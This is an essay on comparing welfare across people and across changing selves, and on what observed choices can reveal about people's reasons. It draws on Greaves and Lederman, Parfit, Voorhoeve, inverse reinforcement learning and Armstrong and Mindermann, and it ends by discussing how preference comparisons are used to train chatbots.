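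Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can sensibly prefer being Laurence, even though she couldn't possibly be Laurence. They use a story from the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in the supermarket was spilling sugar but didn't realise it was him. He straightened the bag in his trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess", which is a different belief from "John Perry is making a mess". Preferences can be first-person in the same way. We can write each option as a pair (*w*, *i*), where *w* is a way the world might be and *i* is the person whose place one occupies in it. An ordinary preference keeps *i* the same, while an extended preference lets it vary. Makena needn't think that she could ever be Laurence, just as a patient with an incurable illness can prefer to be well.

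If people's extended preferences differ, though, we will get different comparisons depending on whom we ask. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would agree. He argued that preferences differ only because of causes such as heredity and experience, so if we include these causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives the same way. Greaves and Lederman follow Broome in rejecting this. The causes that led Olga to value scholarship also led her to prefer being an academic with a history like hers to being a banker with a history like Neil's, and describing those causes to her doesn't undo their effect.

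### Socrates and the Fool

Griffin asks how a judge could compare Socrates with a contented Fool. Socrates struggles to understand and often fails, and his relationships are deep but painful. The Fool enjoys the pleasures of each day. The judge is supposed to imagine being Socrates with his outlook, then the Fool with the Fool's outlook, and see which life she prefers.

If the judge relies on her own outlook, her answer will depend on whether her tastes are closer to Socrates's or the Fool's. She therefore has to set aside her tastes, attitudes and moral views. But on the taste model, where things are valuable because people want them, those are the source of her preferences. Without them she has only her knowledge of human nature and of the two men, which gives her no basis for preferring either life. She could still form a preference if she also knew how valuable each life was, but then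 she would be comparing the lives by their value and not by her preference.

Griffin thinks Harsanyi's appeal to causes only hides this difficulty. A judge who knew enough about the biology and history of Socrates and the Fool could predict what each would want and how strongly, and every other well-informed judge would make the same predictions. But these predictions would only describe the two men's psychology, and the judge's own preference would play no part in them.

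Perhaps she doesn't need a preference of her own if she can place both men's desires on one scale of how strongly human beings want things. Griffin asks what "strongly" means here. Suppose two people want the last piece of cake. One says so passionately, and the other, who was brought up to be reserved, says only that he would quite like it. How intensely people feel their desires depends largely on their upbringing, and it is a poor guide to how much good the cake would do them. Defining the stronger desire as the one a person acts on doesn't help, because acting on it may leave them worse off than acting on another would have.

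### Must Olga agree with Neil about Neil?

Greaves and Lederman also object that, even if judges can form extended preferences, two requirements on a preference-satisfaction theory can conflict. According to the theory, which of Neil's possible lives is better for him depends on how he ranks them. It is also in the spirit of the theory that one life is better than another if everyone prefers it.

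Suppose only Olga's and Neil's preferences count. Let *A*ₒ and *B*ₒ be the lives of an academic and a banker with Olga's values, and let *A*ₙ and *B*ₙ be the same two lives with Neil's values. Olga ranks both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. But they agree that nobody should be too comfortable at work, so in either job, each would rather have the values that don't fit it. Their rankings are both consistent. From best to worst, Olga's is *A*ₙ, *A*ₒ, *B*ₒ, *B*ₙ, and Neil's is *B*ₒ, *B*ₙ, *A*ₙ, *A*ₒ.

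By Olga's ranking of her own possible lives, *A*ₒ is better than *B*ₒ. Both of them prefer *B*ₒ to *B*ₙ. By Neil's ranking of his own possible lives, *B*ₙ is better than *A*ₙ, and both of them prefer *A*ₙ to *A*ₒ. Putting these together gives

*A*ₒ > *B*ₒ > *B*ₙ > *A*ₙ > *A*ₒ,

which means that Olga's life as an academic is better than itself.

The circle would disappear if everyone had to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance. The principle is easy to accept for tastes. The first diner hates beef, but she can agree that if she liked it, she would be better off having some. But Olga thinks so little of a banker's values that she wants an academic career for herself even if she comes to hold those values and the career frustrates them. The second diner feels the same about the pill that would end her objection to meat. We might set the diner's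 case aside because she is thinking of the cattle and not of her own welfare, but that reason doesn't apply to Olga, who is thinking about what would make her own life go well.

A defender of extended preferences could give up the principle and let Olga keep her view. But then the theory can imply that something is better for Neil when he doesn't prefer it, so it is no longer a preference-satisfaction theory.

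He could instead require that informed and rational people never rank two lives against the facts about which is better, but let them disagree when there is no such fact. Then one life can be better than another only if no informed and rational person prefers the other. In a sizable country, at least one such person nearly always will. If even one of them regards education as a curse, we can't say that people are better off with more of it.

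If he insists that rational people would agree about every pair of lives, he can make comparisons again, but this creates two serious problems. First, what Robert would prefer if he were rational would depend on what Sarah would prefer, and might have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if Robert doesn't care about her at all. Second, the explanation is circular, since one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

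Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are not a promising way to compare people's welfare, but not that preference-satisfaction theories are false. They sketch two other ways of making comparisons. The first is to compare where options fall in each person's ranking, so that Olga and Neil are equally well off if each has their favourite life. This seems fair to Olga and Neil, but it would probably make the Fool better off than Socrates because what he wants is easier to get. The second is to accept, as a basic fact, that one person can want something more than another does, as one child might want an extra scoop of ice cream more than another. Anyone who takes this approach would have to answer Griffin's question about what "strongly" means.

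### What we have to share to understand each other

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can understand what other people say and do only by assuming that they share many of our beliefs and values. As Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Davidson thought that interpreting people's behaviour already involves comparing their minds with our own. He therefore denied that we first identify each person's private desires and then look for a way to compare them. For example, if we understand a man's groans and his request for a doctor only because we assume that he minds pain roughly as much as we do, we have already compared his pain with ours.

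This is a good account of how we compare toothaches, but Griffin doubts that it extends to lives guided by different ideals. The values that people must share to understand each other are probably basic ones. To decide whether Socrates is better off than the Fool, a judge has to know how much gaining some understanding of one's place in the universe adds to a life. She could understand everything both men say without having a view about that. Griffin also objects that people's actual desires, which Davidson compares, are a poor guide to their welfare.

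Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, modifies an account of this kind to include how good or bad things feel to the person among the facts an interpreter works from. That should make it easier to compare headaches and dinners. It would probably help less with ideals, since Socrates may feel worse than the Fool on most days and still think he has the better life.

### Desires that people have left behind

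Comparisons like these also arise within a single life, because people change their ideals. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied desires should count a person's past desires.

Many desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like it then. But Parfit's desire to be a poet, which was his strongest desire between the ages of 7 and 24, was unconditional. He wanted to be a poet even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If a person's unconditional desires all count equally, whenever he has them, Parfit still had a strong reason to write poems long after he stopped wanting to. He thought most people would find this hard to believe.

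A desire theorist might reply that a desire stops counting once the person no longer has it. But if it matters that Parfit no longer wants to write poems, it should also matter that he doesn't yet want the things he will want at seventy. The theorist would then have to explain why a prudent person gives full weight to future desires and none to past ones.

We can more easily explain why an abandoned ideal stops counting. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and then ceasing to care what happens to it. If he stopped caring because he decided that Venice wasn't worth saving, he could reasonably ignore his old desire, since it depended on a judgement he now rejects. Likewise, if someone refuted the second diner's argument, she wouldn't keep ordering lentils just because she used to want them. Nobody has shown that poetry isn't worth writing, so Parfit can't dismiss his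 wish to be a poet in this way. Rejecting the judgement behind a desire therefore seems to cancel the desire, while merely losing interest may not.

Parfit makes an exception for changes a person regards as a corruption. A woman who thinks comfort has made her lazy about her ideals may still believe in them but care about them less.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to ideals a person expects to have later. Thomas Nagel described a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If the young man treats both sets of values as mere preferences, he should be careful not to sign petitions that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks the young man can't do this if he regards his values as more than preferences, because he would be giving what he thinks worthless the same weight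 as what he thinks justified. If it is arrogant of him to assume that he is right now and will be wrong later, modesty requires him to give weight not only to his later views but also to the views of everyone else who is as likely to be right.

From this we can tell what a person has reason to do, but it is less clear what follows about how well her life has gone. Suppose the campaigner decides at seventy that there was never anything wrong with the slaughterhouse, and it closes a year later. She has no reason to celebrate. But a theorist who adds up the satisfied desires of her whole life has to count the closure as a large benefit, because she wanted it so much for forty years. If he leaves out desires based on ideals she has abandoned, he has to count it as no benefit at all.

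### The artist who becomes a banker

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that no preference-satisfaction measure can deal properly with changes in preferences based on ideals. He wants a standard of welfare that a society could use for questions of justice without endorsing anyone's view of the good life. One of his examples is Paul, a struggling artist who would rather stay as he is than become a successful banker with a banker's values.

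Voorhoeve measures Paul's extended preferences by giving a score of 1 to the life Paul now considers best and 0 to the one he considers worst. Paul is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. The life of a successful banker with a banker's values scores 0.3. But if Paul became that banker, he would consider that life the best possible and give it a 1.

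We could score each life by the values Paul holds while living it. Becoming a banker would then raise his welfare from 0.8 to 1. On this measure, sending him to business school benefits him more than helping him keep painting, although he doesn't want to become the sort of person who would be glad to have gone. The measure also equates the top of the artist's scale with the top of the banker's, and we would have to make the same assumption to compare Olga with Neil.

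If we use Paul's present values throughout, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But then we are judging the contented banker by ideals he no longer holds. We would have to say that turning him back into an artist would make him better off, even though by then he would think it a disaster.

A compromise would be to average a person's values over the years, giving more weight to those he held for longer. Suppose Paul has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. Voorhoeve points out that, by this measure, evening classes to revive Paul's taste for art would improve his welfare even if he saw no value in taking them.

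A change of taste needn't cause this problem. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans to have fish on her birthday but has come to prefer steak by the time it arrives. Both before and after the change, she ranks every option by how much pleasure it would give her, so she can agree that steak is now better for her. Paul has no such standard that he accepts both before and after his change.

We might want to know why Paul changed his ideal. Voorhoeve sets aside changes that come from coercion, oppression, damaged judgement or unduly limited circumstances, but he doesn't ask whether Paul the banker has discovered something that Paul the artist had missed. He can't ask this and keep the standard neutral between views of the good life. He therefore has to assume that it would be wrong to judge Paul's welfare by an ideal Paul has freely given up, whether Paul had good reasons, bad reasons or none.

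Voorhoeve suggests using a list of things that people with different values can all recognise as important, such as health, leisure, wealth and success in one's main endeavours. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. One objection is that a single list with the same weights for everyone doesn't fully respect each person's own view of their welfare. He answers that no preference-satisfaction measure does either. A council could use such a list to find out whether Olga and Neil are healthy and doing well at work, but not whether scholarship is worth more than money.

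### Giving weight to other selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) is more about how to make a decision when one's values may change than about how to measure welfare. Pettigrew had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He didn't know whether to choose by the values he had or by those he would probably acquire.

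He proposes using a weighted average. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values, and not as one unified person. We can apply a simple version of this to Paul. Suppose he gives a weight of α to his present self and 1 − α to the banker he might become. If he stays an artist, his values don't change, so that life still scores 0.8. Becoming a banker scores

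0.3α + 1(1 − α) = 1 − 0.7α.

Paul should therefore stay an artist if α is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The calculation is easy once he has chosen the weights, but he needs a reason for them. Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to one's present one. He also thinks past selves have a claim if one is now benefiting from sacrifices they made.

One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost the desire and is now committed to physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends ask her to join their band. Suppose she went without holidays when she was younger to save for a recording studio, and will now spend the money on her degree. She may owe something to her younger self, and perhaps she should play with the band at weekends. This is especially plausible if, like Parfit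 with his poems, she still thinks music is worthwhile.

Giving weight to a past view is much less plausible when someone has changed her mind because of an argument. The second diner wouldn't honour her old view of painless killing by eating beef once a month, just as she wouldn't correct a mistake in her accounts by averaging the right and wrong answers. Pettigrew could let her give the old view a weight of zero, but her reason would be that the view was mistaken, not that her former self was too unlike her or had made no sacrifices.

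To give an abandoned ideal weight on either of those other grounds, Pettigrew must assume that it can still have a claim on someone who now rejects it, much as another person's values might. He denies that there is one true utility function that everyone ought to have. We can agree and still think that some changes of mind correct a mistake. Parfit's argument requires only that ideals can be better or worse justified and that a person has to go by what she now believes.

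But another of Pettigrew's examples is awkward for Parfit. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them. She would then think the novel a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Parfit says that someone who can predict a particular change of mind, and expects to be wiser by then, has in effect changed her mind already. Cheragh may well believe that her later standards would be better, but she can't use them yet, because she would have to write the novel to find out what was wrong with it.

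## What can observed choices reveal about the reasons behind them?

Cheragh knows why she wants to write her novel, but a neighbour who sees her turn down invitations and sit at her desk every evening has to guess. The waiter who has watched the two diners refuse beef for years has the same problem, because neither has told him why. He could ask, but people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. Economists and computer scientists have developed ways to infer people's wants from their behaviour without asking them.

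### From choices to utilities

Economists call a preference *revealed* when they infer it from someone's choices alone. A diner who orders lentils when she could have had beef reveals a preference for lentils. To infer this, we have to assume that she knew what was on offer and chose what she preferred. If she sends back a mushroom stew because she thinks it is beef, she hasn't revealed a dislike of mushrooms.

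People also choose differently on different days, even from the same menu. The most common way to allow for this in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. It gives the probability that someone chooses option *x* as

*P*(*x*) = exp(β*u*(*x*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*y*)),

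where the sum covers every option *y* on the menu, including *x* itself. Each option's weight rises exponentially with its utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

With only two options, the rule becomes *P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is the gap in utility between *x* and the alternative. If β is 1, she chooses *x* half the time when the gap is 0, 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and 95.3% of the time when it is 3. In Arrow's utility functions, only the order of the options mattered, but here the size of the gap matters too, because it affects how often she departs from her usual choice. However, her choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap. A diner who orders lentils 95.3% of the time may have a strong preference and act on it rather carelessly,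 or a mild one and act on it very consistently.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how economists derive the Boltzmann rule without assuming that people make mistakes. They suppose that a person always picks the option with the highest value of *u*(*x*) + ε(*x*), where ε(*x*) stands for considerations that she knows about and the observer doesn't. If these hidden terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the observer should expect her choices to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. A diner with a gap of 3 will order beef about one evening in 21, but on this derivation she hasn't made a mistake that evening. Perhaps her host had already cooked it. Since the formula is the same either way, the waiter can't tell from the frequencies whether her exceptions were lapses or had reasons he didn't see.

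### Working backwards to a reward

Many choices matter mainly for their consequences, so an observer has to consider whole sequences of choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a method for doing this. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to taking action *a* in situation *s*. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward function to search for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time, while the inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This is useful when people can do a task well, such as cleaning a table, but can't write down a formula for doing it well.

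The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. To recommend tomorrow's route, it may be enough to know that a cyclist avoids a certain hill. But whether she will ride up it once she has an electric bike depends on why she avoids it. She probably will if she avoids it because it is steep, but not if she avoids it because of the lorries.

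A further difficulty is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Imagine a man who cycles to the marsh every Sunday to watch the birds. We might say that watching them is worth 10 to him and that the ride costs him 4, for a total of 6. But we could equally say that he enjoys the ride, which is worth 3, and that the birds are worth only 3. The total is again 6, so either account explains why he goes. In general, we can replace *r* with

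*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*),

where *s*′ is the situation that comes next, E takes its average value, γ is the discount on later rewards and *h* is any function of the situation we like. This pays the man a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back when he leaves. In the example, with no discounting, the bonus for reaching the marsh is 7. Bonuses of this kind cancel out over time, so they never give him a reason to act differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem: an observer who knows only how someone behaves can't rule out these alternatives, however much data she has.

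But a change in the man's circumstances might rule some of them out. Suppose a flood closes the marsh and the same road now leads only to a car park. He will stay at home if he disliked the ride, but may still go if he enjoyed it, so we may learn more from one Sunday after the flood than from a hundred before it. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant.

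The observer must also know what people believe. Economists usually assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, and then infer their preferences. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers instead assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about where to aim. This was reasonable because hardly anyone doubts that professional tennis players want to win. A waiter knows neither what his customers want nor what they believe. If a customer thinks the restaurant's beef is unsafe, she may refuse it every night without disliking beef or objecting to slaughter.

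### Different properties, the same order

A reward function or a utility function represents how a person ranks her options. To represent *why* she ranks them that way, we need to say what about the options moves her. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose a model that does this. Every option has certain properties, only some of which motivate the person at any given time. Let *M* be the set of properties that motivate her, and let *M*(*x*) be the properties in *M* that option *x* has. She also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks bundles of properties. She prefers *x* to *y* exactly when this relation ranks *M*(*x*) above *M*(*y*), and she is indifferent if it ranks them equally.

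Dietrich and List give the example of a man choosing between cakes. His weighing relation ranks a cake that is both sweet and healthy first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, and last one that is neither. If he cares about both properties, he prefers an unsweetened oat cake to a cream cake. If only sweetness motivates him today, the oat cake has no property he cares about, so he prefers the cream cake. His preference has reversed, but his weighing relation is the same. They suggest that something like this happens when a person who has had gallstones stops caring whether food tastes rich and starts caring whether it is healthy.

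The model can also represent two people who rank the same options in the same order for different reasons. Dietrich and List mention a set of election candidates in which the candidates aged 50 or over are exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. A voter who always supports these candidates may value age or experience, and we can't tell which from her ballots. To find out, we would need to see whether she supports a 60-year-old who has just entered politics.

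The two diners' menu has the same defect, because the only dish that tastes of beef is also the only one that required a killing. We can separate these properties by adding two dishes, one made with beef grown from cells without killing an animal, and the other with too little beef stock to taste.

| Dish | Tastes of beef | Required a killing |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | Yes | Yes |
| Lentils | No | No |
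| Steak grown from cells | Yes | No |
| Lentils cooked with a little beef stock | No | Yes |

The first diner cares only about the taste, so she ranks the two lentil dishes equally, above the two steaks. The second diner likes the taste but objects more strongly to the killing. From best to worst, she ranks the steak grown from cells, the plain lentils, the ordinary steak and the lentils with beef stock. If the kitchen offers only the first two dishes in the table, both diners choose the lentils.

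One worry is that the model could explain any choice if we could change *M* after each one. Dietrich and List reply that we can test it once we add assumptions about which properties can motivate a person, when each does, or how she weighs them. One such assumption can be enough. For instance, if no more than three properties ever motivate someone at once, her ranking can have at most eight levels, because three properties form only eight possible bundles. The waiter needs the simpler assumption that whatever motivated the second diner on Monday still does on Tuesday.

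It is harder to tell from the model whether a change in what motivates a person is an improvement. The smell of frying bacon may make the second diner stop thinking about the pig, while her friend's argument made her care about the years the animal loses. The model can represent both as changes in *M*. If the waiter sees only that her order has changed, he can't tell whether she was tempted or persuaded. Dietrich and List allow a critic to compare the properties that do motivate someone with those that ought to, but the critic has to specify which ones ought to.

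### Putting a new steak on the menu

The waiter could at least find out whether a diner's refusals come from a taste or an ideal. In an illustrative example, he thinks a diner is equally likely to dislike the taste of beef or to object to killing animals. Under either hypothesis, she prefers lentils to steak by a gap of 3 and β is 1, so the Boltzmann rule gives her a 0.953 probability of refusing the steak on any evening.

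After *n* refusals, the probability of the taste hypothesis is

0.5 × 0.953ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.953ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.953ⁿ) = 0.5.

Each refusal is strong evidence that she prefers lentils to steak, but it is no evidence about why. After *n* refusals, he therefore knows no more about her reasons than he did at the start, whether *n* is 3 or 3,000.

Now he offers her the steak grown from cells, and explains what it is. If she dislikes the taste of beef, the gap of 3 still counts against the steak, so she accepts it with a probability of only 1 − 0.953 = 0.047. If she likes the taste and objects only to killing, she may well prefer this steak to lentils. With a gap of 1 in its favour, she accepts it with a probability of 0.731. If she does accept, the probability that she has the ideal rises to

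0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.94.

The waiter has learned more about the diner's reasons from a single dinner than from years of earlier ones. If she refuses, the probability that her preference is based on an ideal falls to about 0.22.

However, he should be more careful about drawing conclusions from a refusal, which is weak evidence against the ideal because she may object to killing and also find meat revolting after thirty years without it. Suppose he adds this combination as a third hypothesis, gives all three the same prior probability, and assumes that on the third she would refuse either steak with a probability of 0.953. If she now refuses the steak grown from cells, the probability that she has the ideal, with or without the disgust, falls only from 0.67 to about 0.56. If she accepts it, that probability rises to about 0.94, so accepting is good evidence of the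 ideal.

Offering a diner lentils cooked in beef stock she can't taste would help show whether she objects to killing animals, because only that objection would give her a reason to refuse them, whether or not meat also disgusts her. The waiter has to tell her about the stock. Otherwise, she might object to killing animals and still eat the lentils because she doesn't know the stock is there.

The waiter might learn her reason without offering a new dish if he could see more of her life. A leather handbag isn't food, but an animal was killed to make it, so her refusal to carry one would be evidence of the ideal rather than of taste. Past choices can show which of two reasons she acted on if the reasons sometimes favoured different options. If she always chooses from the same short menu, the reasons may never favour different dishes, however often she orders.

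Reasons matter even to someone who only wants to predict sales. A wholesaler forecasting next month's orders for ordinary beef can ignore his customers' reasons, but not once steak grown from cells goes on sale, because the two diners will respond to it differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if we don't know why people prefer some options to others, we are unlikely to predict their preferences among new options in ways they would endorse. Economists who estimate preferences from behaviour often also want to predict how people will respond to new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied little. The researchers couldn't rely on evidence from earlier tax cuts, so they estimated car buyers' preferences and used the estimates to predict how a cut would affect those buyers.

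### The last apple

The waiter has assumed that a diner's ranking of two dishes doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The Boltzmann rule includes this assumption. If we divide *P*(*x*) by *P*(*y*), the sum over the menu cancels, leaving exp(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), which doesn't depend on any third option. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest who is passed a fruit basket containing one apple. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had contained two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on how many apples are in the basket.

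Suppose she leaves a single apple with probability 0.9, so she is nine times as likely to leave it as to take it. If someone adds an identical apple, the Boltzmann rule implies that she is still nine times as likely to take nothing as to take either particular apple, so she would take nothing with probability 9/11, or about 0.82. But a polite guest who likes apples will probably take one when there are two. If we inferred her utilities from dinners with a single apple, we would conclude that she doesn't like apples much.

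We could make her choices consistent by describing the options more fully. She declines "the last apple" and accepts "an apple when there is another left". These are different options, so she can rank the first below taking nothing and the second above it. In Dietrich and List's model, the set of available options can help determine which properties motivate a person, so a basket with one apple may make her think about leaving none for anyone else.

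But if we can redescribe options whenever we like, we can make any sequence of choices consistent. We might say she declines "an apple on a Tuesday" and accepts "an apple on a Friday". We prefer to describe the apple she declined as the last one because we know about manners and can see why that would matter to her. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her aims or the norms she follows. An observer therefore needs some idea of what a person's reasons might be before he can say what her options are.

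In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines it if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the extra option suggests what kind of person the acquaintance is. Similarly, the second diner might be happy to order lentils in an unfamiliar restaurant but leave when she notices foie gras on the menu, even though she hasn't changed her mind about lentils.

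### The diner who always defeats herself

The waiter has also assumed that his customers tend to choose what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They represent a person by a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from her behaviour.

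Their theorem assumes that the observer knows how the person's environment works and exactly what she would do in every possible situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her. But he assumes nothing about the planner, which can be any function from rewards to behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is then a planner that produces the first from the second. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. Her behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

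Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising argument is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward or picking the action with the highest reward, take little code.

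In any such language, three absurd explanations of the second diner's behaviour are among the simplest. The first is that she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. The second is that she wants at each moment to do exactly what she is doing. The third is that she wants at each moment *not* to do what she is doing, and always does what she wants least. Each takes hardly more code than a description of her behaviour alone. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because we can compute her behaviour from any explanation that fits it.

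Even if we could exclude these three, a fourth would remain. The sensible explanation is that she wants to avoid beef that required a killing and is fairly good at getting what she wants. If we reverse both parts, she longs for such beef and is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants. This second explanation fits her behaviour just as well and is only slightly longer, since reversing a sign takes little code.

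Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what people want would have to include the size of each such bias, which takes a lot of information, and specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Their claim is plausible, but the case of the self-defeating diner doesn't depend on it.

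Offering a new dish can't show the waiter whether the diner always acts against her own wants. If she longs for beef from slaughtered cattle but always defeats herself, she will accept steak grown from cells exactly as often as the sensible explanation predicts, which is that she wants to avoid such beef and chooses accordingly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same paper, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability. Either theory will do if we only want predictions, but someone who wants to do the diner a favour needs to know which is true. The sensible explanation implies that the waiter should bring her lentils, while the other implies that he should force her to eat steak.

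Nobody takes the second explanation seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest that anyone should. They conclude that we reject it because of assumptions about what people are likely to want and how sensibly they behave, and that we can't have learned these *normative assumptions* from behaviour alone. Davidson would probably have agreed, since a woman who spends her life working against her own wishes doesn't fit his assumption that other people largely share our beliefs and values. Some philosophers would go further and say that if a person reliably avoids something, with no sign of regret, she can't secretly want it. But we couldn't establish this claim about what wanting is by watching what she orders, either.

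Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it might help to know how a person reaches her decisions. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as though he has that pair. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she loves Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, these opposite aims lead to the same choice. If we could see that she was calculating odds and ignoring Bob's face, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we could see this only if we knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob. We could also wait for a hand in which she knew what Bob held, but we would then be assuming again that she acts to get what she wants.

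### Assuming that people think reasonably well

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a better assumption than simplicity may avoid the problem. On the theory of *resource rationality*, people who seem irrational are often making good use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who orders the same lunch every day may be saving herself the effort of comparing forty dishes. An observer who accepts this theory expects people's mistakes to come mainly from thinking too little, and gives more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. If the second diner once grabbed a sausage roll while running for a train, the observer would treat that as weaker evidence of what she values than her letter to the council.

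This is a good way to interpret most people, and it excludes the self-defeating diner because it assumes that people use their limited thinking to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are open about this assumption, since they recommend the theory partly because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures. The limits on her thinking wouldn't exclude her on their own, because she has to think as hard to find the worst option as a sensible person does to find the best. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures of complexity that include the time a calculation takes, and they argue that the absurd explanations still do well, at least if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reply therefore offers a plausible normative assumption, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that we need one.

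Armstrong and Mindermann had doubts about theories of this kind. They thought it would be extremely difficult to explain human biases as the best use of limited thinking in some ancestral environment, and that doing so would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. This objection is weaker if an observer uses the theory only to judge how people think, and infers their goals from what they do.

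Later mathematical results don't remove the need for such an assumption either. The 2021 proof about observing someone in two environments applies when we already know the rule that connects her rewards to her choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires less, and shows how to learn from several people when none of them chooses perfectly. The observer states in advance a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best, then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within her limit. Each additional person can rule out more reward functions but can't restore any. Under certain conditions, this recovers the reward functions that would make ideal behaviour best, even if nobody in the group comes close to behaving ideally.

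The result depends on the stated limits. If the observer sets a limit too low, he may rule out the true reward function, and if he sets it too high, he learns little from that person. To judge how far someone falls short of what she wants, he must already know something about what that is. In practice, he often does. A driving instructor can tell roughly how good her pupils are because she knows they are trying not to hit anything. Ideals are harder, because people who disagree about what is worth doing will also disagree about who falls short.

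Knowing the correct limit would not help the waiter identify the diner with the ideal either, because both diners are very good at getting what they want, and both want lentils when they order from the old menu.

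## How could a learning system take account of people's reasons?

The waiter could have asked the diner why she refuses beef. A chatbot can ask questions too, and it has learned from a great deal of writing about whether killing animals is wrong. But the best-known way of training chatbots relies on someone picking the better of two answers, which provides much less information.

### What a comparison records

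A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict how a passage will continue. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation isn't always a helpful answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers have the model write two answers to the same request and ask a rater to choose between them. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer. These scores serve as the utilities in the Boltzmann rule, so the further one answer scores above the other, the more likely a rater should be to choose it. The developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a later method, learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

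Suppose both diners rate two answers to the question "What should I cook tonight?" One is a recipe for beef stew and the other is for lentil soup. Both diners choose the soup, so the developers get two identical records without reasons. A third rater may have chosen the soup only because its recipe was easier to follow. If someone later asks about steak grown from cells, these records don't show which of the three would approve of it.

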